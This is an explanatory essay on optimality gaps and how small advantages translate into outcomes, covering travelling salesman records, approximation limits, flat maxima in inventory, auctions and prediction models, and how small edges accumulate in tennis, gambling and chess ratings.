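# When small optimality gaps decide a competition

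## What an optimality gap is and why its value depends on the goal

An optimality gap is how far a plan falls short of the best possible plan, usually given as a percentage. The term comes from mathematical optimisation, the study of how to pick the best option from a very large set, such as the shortest delivery route or the cheapest factory schedule. If the shortest route through a set of customers is 100 km and a dispatcher's plan takes 102 km, the plan has a gap of 2%.

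Whether 2% matters depends on what the plan is for. A driver who only has to finish by evening will hardly notice two extra kilometres. But if a rival van drives the shorter route at the same speed, and the customer hires whoever arrives first, those two kilometres lose the driver the job.

The difference matters in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some argue that computationally hard problems would leave even a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, only slightly better than its rivals. Others, such as the essayist Gwern in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reply that a slight advantage can be enough to win.

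### The travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once. There are 12 possible round trips with five cities and about 61 quadrillion with 20. The problem is hard because there are so many trips and nobody has found a fast method that works on every map. Twenty names can be put in even more orders, but a computer alphabetises them immediately because there are fast methods for sorting.

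The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page keeps the records for tours of 1,904,711 places around the world, including towns, villages and several Antarctic research bases. The best tour so far, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is 7,515,755,912 metres long. Nobody knows the length of the shortest tour, but a program called Concorde established in June 2007 that no tour can be shorter than 7,512,218,268 metres. The difference is about 3,538 km, so Nagata's tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the best possible one. The true gap may well be smaller and could even be zero.

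Concorde gets such a lower bound by solving an easier problem, using a method that the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* page describes. Each link between two cities gets a number, 1 if the tour uses the link and 0 if it does not. In any real tour, the numbers on the links at each city add up to two, and the numbers on the links that connect any group of cities to the rest add up to at least two. The easier problem keeps these rules but also allows fractions. Its solution is the assignment with the smallest total length, where each link's length is multiplied by its number. Computers handle this version well. Every real tour is still a candidate, so the smallest total cannot exceed the length of the shortest tour. Adding more rules that all tours obey raises the bound.

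A published gap therefore depends on both the length of the tour and the bound, and either can change. In December 2003 Keld Helsgaun, the leading specialist in finding good tours, produced a world tour of 7,516,353,779 metres, which the University of Waterloo could certify only to within 0.076% of optimal. Against the 2007 bound, the same tour is within 0.055%. Gwern cites a gap of 0.0474% "by 2007", but 2007 is the year of the bound, and the percentage matches the tour that Helsgaun found in October 2011.

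Proving how good a plan is can also take far more work than finding it. In December 2024 Helsgaun received the data for a tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. An hour later he had a tour 0.09% longer than the shortest possible, and the next day he had one that turned out to be optimal. The Waterloo team used about 44 years of processor time over three months to prove that no shorter tour exists.

### What hardness rules out

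The TSP is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. As Roughgarden (2020) explains in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, if the conjecture is true, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem returns a wrong answer or takes too long on some inputs. It may still be correct and fast on others.

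An approximation algorithm is a fast method that may miss the optimum but has a proven limit on its error. Its approximation ratio is the guaranteed worst-case ratio between its solution and the optimum. The classic example is the algorithm for the traveling salesman problem that Nicos Christofides published in 1976. Its ratio is 3/2, so its tour is never more than 50% longer than the shortest one. It assumes the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third city is never shorter than going direct.

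The algorithm begins by joining all the cities with the shortest possible network. This network is shorter than the shortest tour, because removing one link from a tour leaves a network that still joins every city. The algorithm then pairs off the cities where an odd number of links meet, keeping the total length of the added links as small as possible. These links add at most half the length of the shortest tour, because that tour, cut down to those cities, splits into two such pairings, and the shorter one is at most half the tour's length. A single closed circuit can now follow every link once. Skipping any city the circuit has already reached turns it into a tour at most one and a half times as long as the shortest.

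For about 50 years, nobody improved on the approximation ratio of 3/2 for the travelling salesman problem with general distances that obey the triangle inequality. Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan then lowered it by about 10⁻³⁶, according to *TSP integrality gap via 2-edge-connected multisubgraph problem under coincident IP optima* (2025).

Results on hardness of approximation show that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution within a certain distance of the optimum. How strict this limit is depends on the problem. *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP* (Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng, 2026) covers the main cases for the TSP and proves a new limit for maps on which every distance is either 1 or 2. When distances satisfy the triangle inequality, the strictest limit in the table comes from Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial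 Structures*. They found a key component of their proof with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves code.

| Distances between cities | Best ratio that a fast algorithm guarantees | Ratio that no fast algorithm can guarantee to beat, unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive numbers | No fixed ratio | Every fixed ratio |
| Triangle inequality holds | Just under 3/2 | 111/110, or 0.9% too long |
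| Only 1 or 2 | 8/7 | 2639/2634, or 0.2% too long |
| Straight-line distances in a plane | As close to 1 as one likes | No limit above 1 |

Other problems are hard even to approximate well. In one, the goal is to satisfy as many equations as possible from a long list, where each equation specifies whether the sum of three 0-or-1 variables is even or odd. Tossing a coin for every variable satisfies about half the equations. Liu and colleagues build on a 2001 theorem by Johan Håstad, who proved that it is NP-hard to tell lists where some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations from lists where no assignment satisfies much more than half. A fast method guaranteed to do noticeably better than coin tossing would tell them apart, so no such method exists unless P = NP.

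### Worst cases and typical cases

All these limits concern the worst possible input. Gaps on typical inputs are often much smaller. Christofides' algorithm guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest one, but Genova and Williamson (2015), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Best-of-Many Christofides' Algorithm*, report that its tours are usually about 9 to 10% too long. The newer variants they tested were 3 to 7% too long on ordinary maps, and less than 1% too long on instances they built from real networks. The Lin–Kernighan heuristic, on which Helsgaun based his program, has no guarantee but does better than Christofides' algorithm.

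A world tour within 0.0471% of the optimum does not contradict a theorem that puts a 0.9% guarantee out of reach, because the theorem is about methods that must succeed on every map, and the world is one map. Roughgarden's best-known example of this mismatch between worst-case results and practical performance is the simplex method for linear programming (optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints). In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed inputs on which it takes exponentially long, yet it routinely solves practical problems with millions of variables.

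Competition weakens this reassurance somewhat, because an adversary sometimes does pick the algorithm's input. Roughgarden calls the worst-case view "rather paranoid" outside security applications, since it treats the input as if an adversary had picked it to suit the algorithm's weaknesses. Gwern mentions Quicksort, a sorting method that is usually very fast but that an attacker can slow down badly by supplying the lists it handles worst.

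### Gap, edge and outcome

People arguing about small advantages often confuse three quantities: each rival's gap to the optimum, the edge between the rivals, and the difference in what they end up with. Suppose the best possible score on a task is 100, and Anna scores 98 while Ben scores 97. Anna's gap is 2%, Ben's gap is 3%, and Anna's edge is one point. Their earnings also depend on how scores are rewarded. Anna earns about 1% more than Ben if the task pays by the point, but if the higher score wins a contract, she gets the whole contract and Ben earns nothing.

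An optimality gap limits the edge one rival can have over another. Let V be the value of the best possible plan, and suppose both rivals reach at least a fraction 1 − g of it. Both scores then lie between (1 − g)V and V, so they differ by at most gV. The edge equals gV only if one rival scores V and the other scores (1 − g)V. Usually it is smaller, sometimes far smaller. Nagata's world tour beat the previous record, Helsgaun's tour of 2021, by 44 metres, while the certified gap of both tours is about 80,000 times as large.

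The inequality is useful only when g is small, and a problem's hardness does not guarantee that. For example, a method may satisfy just over half of a list of parity equations when nearly all of them can be satisfied together. Then g is close to one half, and a rival with a better method for that list could almost double the score. The edge is sure to be small only when both sides are already close to the best, which has to be shown case by case.

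Even then, the inequality applies only to the score. The value of gV depends on how the score translates into something people care about, and a small change in score can make a large difference even without a rival. Gwern's example is shipping, where profits are only a few percent of revenue. If a haulier has revenue of 100, transport costs of 60 and other costs of 37, routes that cut its transport costs by 1% save 0.6 and raise profit from 3 to 3.6, an increase of 20%. The same saving is 1% of transport costs and 20% of profit, and people arguing about small advantages don't always say which measure they are using.

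### Absolute goals and relative payoffs

An absolute goal is one whose value depends only on how well the plan itself does. A family planning a 1,000 km holiday drive has such a goal. A gap of 0.0471% would add 471 metres to their drive, and the loss would be the same whether or not the neighbours had found a better route.

A relative payoff depends on doing better than someone else. The Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict how customers would rate films, is a clear example. Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) reported that when the contest ended in 2009, after three years of work, two teams, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos and The Ensemble, had the same final score. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the $1 million because it had submitted its entry minutes earlier, which broke the tie under the rules. Netflix had an absolute goal, better predictions, and either model would have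 served it almost equally well.

The clearest case of a relative payoff is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In chess, the standard example, a win scores one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing, so the two scores always add up to one. Many relative payoffs are not zero-sum. When a haulier wins a contract because its shorter routes allow a lower price, its competitor loses the work, but the customer gains too.

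### Elo ratings

Chess also has a well-tested formula for turning an edge into an outcome. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American statistician, devised a scale of playing strength on which only the difference between two ratings counts. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score, meaning the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With d = 20 this gives about 52.9%, and with d = 100 about 64%. The rating conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), lists .53 and .64 for these differences. Between nearly equal players, each extra rating point adds about 0.14 percentage points to the expected score. The curve flattens as the difference grows, and at 400 points the stronger player's expected score is about 91%.

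In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg checked the formula against roughly 2.1 million games between players rated 2,000 or higher and judged it largely accurate. The biggest error came from ignoring the advantage of playing white and so moving first, which Berg put at about 35 rating points, more than a 20-point edge in skill.

Elo ratings measure one player's edge over another, not either player's optimality gap. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would change no predictions. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64%, whether both are beginners or both are close to perfect play. Measuring a chess player's gap requires a different metric, and the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) lists several. One is average centipawn loss, which is how much worse a player's moves are on average,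 in hundredths of a pawn, than the moves a very strong program prefers. Even that measures the gap to the program's play, which may also be imperfect.

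## When near-optimal plans are good enough

A plan can differ a lot from the best plan and still be worth almost as much. This often happens when someone chooses a quantity, such as the size of an order, and the payoff rises and falls smoothly around a peak.

### The flat maximum

Let f(x) be the payoff from choosing x, and let x* be the best choice. The curve is level at the top of a smooth peak, so a small step away from x* costs almost nothing. The payoff falls only because the slope steepens with distance. If c is the curvature at the peak (how fast the slope changes) and e = x − x* is the error, then for small errors

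f(x*) − f(x) ≈ ½ce².

The loss grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Decision researchers call a peak a flat maximum if sizeable errors near it reduce the payoff only slightly. Equal reductions in error also add less to the payoff as a plan improves. Cutting an error from 10 units to 9 raises the payoff by 9.5c, while cutting it from 2 to 1 raises it by only 1.5c. Two rivals near the peak therefore get nearly the same payoff, even if one's error is half the other's.

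A standard formula from inventory theory shows how flat a peak can be. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 bags of coffee a year, each order costs $20 to place whatever its size, and storing a bag for a year costs $4. Large orders mean few deliveries but a full storeroom. If D is yearly sales, K the cost of placing an order, h the yearly storage cost per bag and Q the order size, the yearly cost is

KD/Q + hQ/2,

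because the shop places D/Q orders and holds Q/2 bags on average. The cost is lowest at Q* = √(2KD/h), which is 100 bags here. At that size the two terms are equal, at $200 each. Ordering k times the best quantity divides the first term by k and multiplies the second by k, so the cost relative to the optimum is (k + 1/k)/2.

With k = 1.2 the ratio is 1.017, so an order 20% too large raises the cost by 1.7%, from $400 to about $407. An order 50% too large raises it by 8.3%. Forecast errors also have a limited effect on cost, because Q* depends on the square root of sales. A manager who overestimates sales by 44% orders 20% too much, which raises the cost by the same 1.7%.

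### Close calls are cheap to get wrong

Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) showed in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* that yes-or-no decisions in psychology experiments can also have flat maxima. Experimenters often pay people for correct answers to encourage them to answer as well as they can. In one example, a person says which of two objects is brighter and earns one cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The best rule is to name the first object whenever it is more than 50% likely to be the brighter one.

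Now suppose the person names the first object only when that chance exceeds 75%. If all chances from 0 to 100% are equally common, the person earns only about 8% less than with the best rule. Even a person who picks a new cutoff at random on every trial earns no more than 12% less.

The losses are small because a wrong cutoff changes only the close decisions, where a mistake costs least. With a cutoff of 60%, the person departs from the best rule in one trial out of ten and loses an average of a tenth of a cent each time. That comes to a hundredth of a cent per trial, or 1.3% of earnings.

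Von Winterfeldt and Edwards concluded that people can learn from payments what to do but lose little by not doing it. They also thought that flat maxima help explain how the world copes with so many poor decisions, but they admitted that they could not cite a string of experiments showing how flatness affects behaviour. A small percentage can still be a lot of money, since 1% of a billion-dollar decision is $10 million.

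### The dispute over auction experiments

Economists had a similar argument about first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. A higher bid wins more often but leaves less profit. In laboratory auctions, people tend to bid more than game theory predicts for bidders who care only about their average profit. James Cox, Vernon Smith and James Walker, who ran many of these experiments, attributed this to risk aversion. In 1989 Glenn Harrison objected that even bids far from the prediction reduced the subjects' expected earnings only slightly, so they had little reason to avoid them.

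An auction with four bidders illustrates Harrison's point. Each bidder has a private value for the item, drawn at random between $0 and $10. In theory, each bids three-quarters of that value. Someone who values the item at $5 should therefore bid $3.75, which earns 15.6 cents on average if the others follow the theory. Bidding 10% more earns 14.6 cents, so the mistake costs one cent.

Economists replying in the *American Economic Review* in 1992 pointed out that flat payoffs would explain scattered bids, but that bids in the experiments were too high far more often than too low. In the example, bidding 10% too little costs only 0.8 cents, so flat payoffs give no reason to overbid rather than underbid. In 2002 Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey compared two auctions with the same predicted bids, one of which made overbidding cheaper. People bid more in that auction, but they overbid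 in both. The cost of an error seems to affect how often people make it, but it does not account for all the overbidding.

### Equal weights

Many predictions come from a linear model, which multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results. Regression, the usual statistical method, finds the weights that best fit past cases. A much cruder method puts all the variables on the same scale and weights them equally. The psychologist Robyn Dawes compared both methods with human judges in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The table gives the correlations he reported between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

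| Prediction | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | .28 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students | .33 and .37 (two groups of judges) | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Values that a formula gave to ellipses | .84 | .97 | Not reported | .97 |

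Equal weights beat the average judge every time. They also predicted grades and faculty ratings better than regression did, but not psychiatric diagnoses, perhaps because 861 patients were enough to estimate the 11 regression weights well. Even random weights, with only the direction of each variable fixed in advance, did about as well on average as models that imitated the judges.

Dawes explained these results by a flat maximum, meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions. If X and Y are unrelated variables on the same scale, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of .80. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's simplest example, which predicts a couple's happiness by comparing how often they have sex with how often they argue. In one data set, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while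 28 of 30 happy couples did the opposite.

When several models predict about equally well, a forecaster can pick one that is inexpensive to build and easy to use, as *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) describes.

But the weights matter more when the variables are negatively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of −.80, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y are uncorrelated. Negative correlations can easily arise when a decision-maker drops every dominated option, meaning one that some other option equals or beats on every count, because most of the remaining options are good in one respect and poor in another. Stillwell and Edwards showed that the choice of weights matters again once the dominated options are gone.

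Dawes's own example of a successful equal-weight decision is the choice of a bullet for the Denver police. The bullets varied in how well they stopped an attacker and how likely they were to cause harm. Only eight were not dominated, and any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight, but which one depended on the weights.

### Equal-split portfolios

In finance, the equal-weight rule divides money evenly among the available assets. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared it with 14 models for choosing an optimal portfolio, using seven sets of market data. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. None of the 14 models was consistently better than the equal-weight rule.

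Each month, the main test in an earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), used each model to choose a portfolio for the next month from the previous 120 months of returns. On portfolios of US industry sectors, the classic model, which balances average return against variance, had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the equal split. The best fixed portfolio, chosen with hindsight, would have had 0.38.

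So these results are not mainly due to a flat maximum. The equal split did much worse than the hindsight optimum, although that optimum is overstated because it partly reflects luck in the data. The optimising model did badly because small errors in its inputs caused huge errors in its portfolio. The draft describes two assets, each with an average return of 8% a year and a volatility (standard deviation) of 20%, with a correlation of .99 between them. The best portfolio is half of each. If an investor wrongly estimates one return at 9%, the model puts 635% of the money into that asset and −535% into the other, which means borrowing the other asset and selling it. That portfolio still earns 8% on average, but its volatility is about 26%.

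DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the classic model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023 in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*. They also found that no strategy won on every data set and measure, although more strategies beat the equal split in particular cases than in the original study.

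The equal split can also be close to optimal. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, proved that its Sharpe ratio approaches the best possible as the number of assets grows, if one common factor drives all returns and the other risks average out. They also found that mixing it with an optimised portfolio improves on it when there are few assets relative to the amount of data. With many assets, adding signals from machine learning improves on it as long as the signals stay profitable.

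### Pass marks and shared gains

Some goals have a threshold, and any plan that reaches it is good enough. A bridge, for example, has to carry its traffic. If the engineers use 5% more steel than the cheapest safe design needs, the town pays once for the extra steel, and people can cross the river just as well.

A vaccine can also be good enough without being the best available. An outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose each case would infect three people if nobody were protected, and everyone is then vaccinated. A vaccine that blocks 90% of infections reduces that number to 0.3, and one that blocks 95% reduces it to 0.15. The second vaccine prevents more cases, but either one ends the outbreak.

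Small gaps also matter less when gains are shared. If two villages build a well together and their design gives 2% less water than the best one, each village gets 2% less, and neither gains from the other's loss. If one village later finds a better design, both can use it.

### Where flatness fails

Some peaks are sharp, and near them the loss is proportional to the error. Suppose a baker knows that customers will want 100 loaves, earns $2 on each loaf sold and loses $1 on each loaf left over. Baking 20 loaves too few costs $40 and baking 10 too few costs $20, so halving the error only halves the loss. Linear programming problems also have this kind of optimum, because the best solution lies at a corner where several constraints meet.

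A small gap between two plans can decide the outcome when a threshold lies between them. The five-percentage-point gap in the vaccine example would do so for measles, which is far more contagious. Each measles case might infect 15 people if nobody had protection. A vaccine that blocks 95% of infections reduces that number to 0.75 and the outbreak ends, but one that blocks 90% reduces it only to 1.5 and the outbreak grows.

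Flatness also doesn't help if the plan is optimal for the wrong goal. Suppose the coffee in the shop goes stale, and the true cost of keeping a bag for a year is $16, not $4. The best order is then 50 bags. A manager who orders 100 has a gap of zero according to the formula but pays 25% more than necessary. Small gaps also matter when payoffs depend on rank, because finishing just behind a rival can mean losing the whole prize.

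### Small private losses, large market effects

An error that does little harm to the person who makes it can do much more harm to others. In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed that this can happen across a whole economy. Because a firm's profit is nearly flat around its maximum, a firm that fails to adjust its price after a small shock loses an amount that depends on the square of its error. The effect on the market is roughly proportional to the error itself, so for small errors it is much larger than the firm's loss.

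In a simplified example, each firm's best price is $1, its cost per item is 80 cents, and a 1% rise in its own price cuts its sales by about 5%. Total spending in the economy then falls by 1%, and so do costs. A firm that leaves its price unchanged now charges about 1% too much and earns 0.1% less profit than it could. But if all firms do this, the lower spending buys 1% fewer goods, so output falls by 1%. If spending falls by 5%, each firm loses about 2.3% of its profit by keeping its price unchanged and output falls by 5%, so the profit loss is smaller relative to the output loss when the shock is small.

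Only some firms have to behave this way, and prices need not be sticky. In the competitive model of *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations*, if all firms were fully rational, wages and prices would absorb any change in demand and output would stay the same. But if some firms follow a simple rule, such as hiring and producing more whenever demand rises, output moves with demand, even though the rule costs those firms very little.

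## How small edges add up over many decisions

Near a flat maximum, a slightly better plan is worth almost nothing in any single decision. But many contests consist of thousands of decisions, and a small edge in each can add up.

### The accumulation rule

Suppose two delivery firms make the same N trips of about 100 km each. Firm A's routes are shorter by an average of e = 0.1 km, but the difference on any one trip is mostly luck, with a standard deviation of s = 10 km.

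After N trips, A's expected lead is Ne. If luck on one trip has nothing to do with luck on the next, the variances add up, so the lead has a variance of Ns² and a standard deviation of s√N. The expected lead therefore grows in proportion to N, but the noise grows only with its square root. For large N the lead roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the chance that A has driven less in total is about

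Φ(e√N / s),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lies less than z standard deviations above its mean.

| Trips | A's expected lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that A is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 km | 100 km | 54% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 km | 1,000 km | 84% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 km | 3,160 km | 99.9% |

A's expected lead is 0.1% of the distance in every row. But if a customer awards a contract to whichever firm has driven less, A is almost certain to get it after 100,000 trips.

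The rule also gives the number of decisions needed for a given level of confidence. A needs about 27,000 trips for a 95% chance of being ahead. With half the edge, it would need four times as many trips, because N is proportional to the square of s/e.

Gwern argues similarly that human intelligence has little to do with any one day's decisions but correlates strongly with how people's lives turn out, because its benefits add up while random noise starts to cancel out.

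### From points to matches in tennis

A tennis match is a long series of points, and mathematicians have worked out how a player's chance of winning a point translates into a chance of winning the match. The standard model assumes that the chance is the same on every point and that points are independent. A game goes to the first player with at least four points and a lead of two. If a player wins each point with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of winning the game is

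p⁴(1 + 4q + 10q²) + 20p³q³ · p²/(p² + q²).

The first part covers wins by 4–0, 4–1 and 4–2. The second covers games that reach 3–3, which can happen in 20 different orders. From there the player wins the next two points with probability p² and loses both with probability q². Otherwise the score is level again, so the chance of winning from 3–3 is p²/(p² + q²).

The same kind of calculation gives the chance of winning a set from the chance of winning a game, and then the chance of winning the match. A player who wins 51% of points, serving or receiving, wins

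- 52.5% of games,
- 57.1% of sets,
- 60.6% of best-of-three matches,
- 63.2% of best-of-five matches.

Newton and Keller (2005), in *Probability of Winning at Tennis I. Theory and Data*, compared the game formula with results from the 2002 US Open and Wimbledon. Pete Sampras won 73% of the points he served at the US Open. The formula predicts that he would win 93% of his service games, and he won 95%.

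The accumulation rule gives nearly the same answers without using the scoring rules. Count a won point as +1 and a lost point as −1, so that a 51% player has an edge of 0.02 per point and a standard deviation of about 1. A best-of-three match between close rivals lasts about 160 points, and the rule gives that player a 60% chance of winning more points than the opponent. *"Game, Set, Match" Double Delight Watching a Grand Slam Tennis Match* (Peña, Das and Wu, 2026) gives an example in which one player wins 60% of points on serve and the other 55%. The better server wins 79.5% of best-of-five matches, which last about 255 points on average, and the accumulation rule gives 79%.

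The two methods agree because tennis scoring comes close to a plain count of points. According to Tennis Abstract's *Roger Federer, Lottery Winner*, only 4.5% of matches on the men's tour go to the player who won fewer points. But a player who wins 51% of the points in a match is much more likely to win it than a player who has a 51% chance on each point. Inpredictable's *Tennis matches and luck* (2014) found that in men's best-of-three matches from 2008 to 2013, players who won between 51% and 52% of the points won 87% of the time. A player with a 51% chance on each point often wins fewer than half of them through bad luck.

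### Gambler's ruin

A tennis game tied at three points each is a small case of gambler's ruin, a problem in which two players bet against each other until one has nothing left. Each tennis player is two points from losing, as if each started with two coins and gave one to their opponent for every lost point.

In the general problem, a player wins each one-unit bet with probability p. Let h(i) be the player's chance of taking everything when holding i units. The next bet leaves the player with i + 1 units or i − 1, so

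h(i) = p·h(i + 1) + q·h(i − 1).

Rearranging this shows that each extra unit raises the chance by q/p times as much as the unit before it. If both players start with n units, then h(0) = 0 and h(2n) = 1, and adding up the steps gives

h(n) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)ⁿ).

Two players start with equal stakes and bet one unit at a time until one is broke. A player who wins 51% of the bets takes everything about 98% of the time if each starts with 100 units, 60% if each starts with 10, and 51% if each starts with one. Betting 10 units at a time with 100 units each is equivalent to betting one at a time with 10 each, so a weaker player has a better chance with a few large bets than with many small ones.

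The 100-unit game lasts about 4,800 bets on average. If the players instead stopped after exactly 4,800 bets, the 51% player would be ahead only 92% of the time. Playing to ruin favours the better player more because the game continues until one side is far ahead.

A small edge is much less useful to a player who can't survive a run of bad luck. A player who wins 51% of one-unit bets and starts with 10 units against an opponent with 1,000 goes broke about two times out of three.

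### Match length in backgammon

Backgammon players use a rating formula in which the length of the match appears explicitly. Larry Kaufman adapted the chess system to the game in 1991, and the online server FIBS took up the idea. If one player's rating is D points higher and the match is played to n points, that player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D√n/2000)).

A player with a 100-point rating advantage has a 52.9% chance of winning a one-point match, 58.5% for a nine-point match and 64% for a 25-point match. In a 25-point match √n is 5, so the formula matches the chess formula.

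The accumulation rule suggests the square root because a longer match contains more games, and the edge grows relative to the noise with the square root of their number. But this is only an approximation. Free Range Stats' *Simulating backgammon players' Elo ratings* (2015) doubts that the square root has a strong theoretical basis, because backgammon has a doubling cube, which lets players raise the stakes during a game.

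### Errors with a common cause

The accumulation rule assumes that luck on one decision is independent of luck on the others. Suppose a farmer plants a wheat variety that yields slightly more than a rival's on average but does worse in wet summers. Planting it in 1,000 fields instead of 10 hardly improves the chance of beating the rival this year, because a wet summer affects all the fields. Growing it for more years helps more. A hailstorm that destroys the same share of both farmers' crops barely matters, because only the difference between their yields counts.

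To put this in the formula, let r be the correlation between the luck on any two decisions. The variance of the lead is then Ns² + N(N − 1)rs². For large N the second term dominates, and the standard deviation is about Ns√r. The noise now grows as fast as the expected lead Ne, so the chance of being ahead levels off at

Φ(e / (s√r)),

however many decisions there are. The table uses the delivery firms' edge, e/s = 0.01.

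| Decisions | Independent luck | r = 0.0001 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 54% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 76% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 83% | 54% |
| No limit | 100% | 84% | 54% |

With r = 0.01, the common cause accounts for only 1% of the variance on each decision, so someone looking at individual decisions would hardly notice it. Yet it keeps the better side's chance of winning from rising above 54%, however many decisions there are. Even an unlimited number of such decisions helps the better side no more than 1/r, or 100, independent ones would.

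The better side can still win with a larger edge. If e were three times s√r, its chance of winning would level off at 99.9%. It can also look for decisions that don't share the same cause, as a farmer does by planting in regions with different weather.

### Roger Federer's record

A mild version of this problem helps explain the record of the tennis player Roger Federer. In *Roger Federer Holds Court at Dartmouth Commencement*, Federer (2024) said that he had won almost 80% of his 1,526 singles matches but only 54% of the points. The ATP Tour, which runs men's professional tennis, lists 1,251 wins and 275 losses, a win rate of 82%.

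A player with a 54% chance of winning each point would win about 86% of best-of-three matches and 91% of best-of-five matches. Taking serve into account raises the prediction. Federer won 70% of points on his own serve and 40% on his opponents', for which the tables in Newton and Keller give 89% and 94%.

The main reason for the shortfall is probably that 54% is an average. Federer's chance of winning a point depended on the opponent, the surface and his form, which affected every point in a match. Suppose his chance was 56% in half of his matches and 52% in the other half. If all were best-of-three, he would win 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, or about 82.5% overall. His chance of winning a match is nine percentage points higher in the first group than it would be at a constant 54%, but 15 lower in the second. This variation corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.0016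 between two points in the same match in the formula above.

That example shows that modest variation would be enough, but not how much Federer's chance of winning a point really varied. The Tennis News (2020) reported that he won 55.9% of points in the matches he won and 47.6% in those he lost. Luck alone would produce most of that difference, because a player who has a bad run of points usually loses the match.

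He also lost many close matches. Tennis Abstract's *The Tennis 128* counts 36 matches that he lost despite winning more than half the points, and only 11 that he won with fewer than half. An even split would have given him 12 or 13 more wins, raising his record from 82% to less than 83%. Points in real matches are not perfectly independent, but Newton and Keller cite a study of four years of Wimbledon matches that found only a small departure from independence.

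### Checking the five-game calculation

To show how small advantages build up, Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94%. Gwern concludes that it would win about 94% of single games but 99.8% of five-game matches.

The 99.8% is correct if Komodo wins 94% of games and loses the rest. The chance of winning three games before losing three is then

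0.94³ × (1 + 3 × 0.06 + 6 × 0.06²) = 0.998.

Komodo's expected score of 94% counts each draw as half a win, so it is not the chance of winning a game. If Komodo wins 90% of games, draws 8% and loses 2%, its expected score is still 94%, and it finishes ahead in 99.9% of five-game matches. If it wins 88% and draws the rest, it fails to finish ahead only when all five games are draws, which happens about once in 40,000 matches. Ignoring draws therefore slightly understates Komodo's chance of finishing ahead, because at the same expected score, draws make the match score vary less.

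The ratings are a bigger source of doubt. Elo differences are most meaningful among players who regularly play each other, and chess programs get their ratings mainly by playing other programs. The five games may not be independent either, since a human who found a weakness in the program could exploit it again in the next game.

A 476-point rating difference is a large edge. A player with a small edge, who wins 55% of games with no draws, wins only 59% of five-game matches. That player would need a match of about 820 games to have a 99.8% chance of finishing ahead.

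## From better moves to more wins in chess and Go

A chess game is a series of decisions, so small edges also add up within a single game. Chess is easier to study than most contests because programs far stronger than any person can score every move. Researchers can use these scores to measure how much better a player's moves have to be to win more often.

### Putting a number on a move

A chess engine is a program that searches ahead through possible moves and evaluates how far one side is ahead in each position, usually in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If White's best move keeps the evaluation at +40 but White plays one that leads to +10, that move loses 30 centipawns. The best move loses nothing. As the chess site Lichess points out, a move can't improve a player's chances, because a position that offers a good move is already good. The loss is therefore the optimality gap of a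 single move, as far as the engine can tell.

Lichess converts an evaluation of c centipawns into a percentage chance of winning with the formula

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1).

The formula for win percentage simplifies to 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)), where c is the evaluation in centipawns. It gives 50% at zero, 59% at +100 and 75% at +300. The formula is the Elo curve with an evaluation in place of a rating difference, so a one-pawn lead is worth as much as a 64-point rating advantage.

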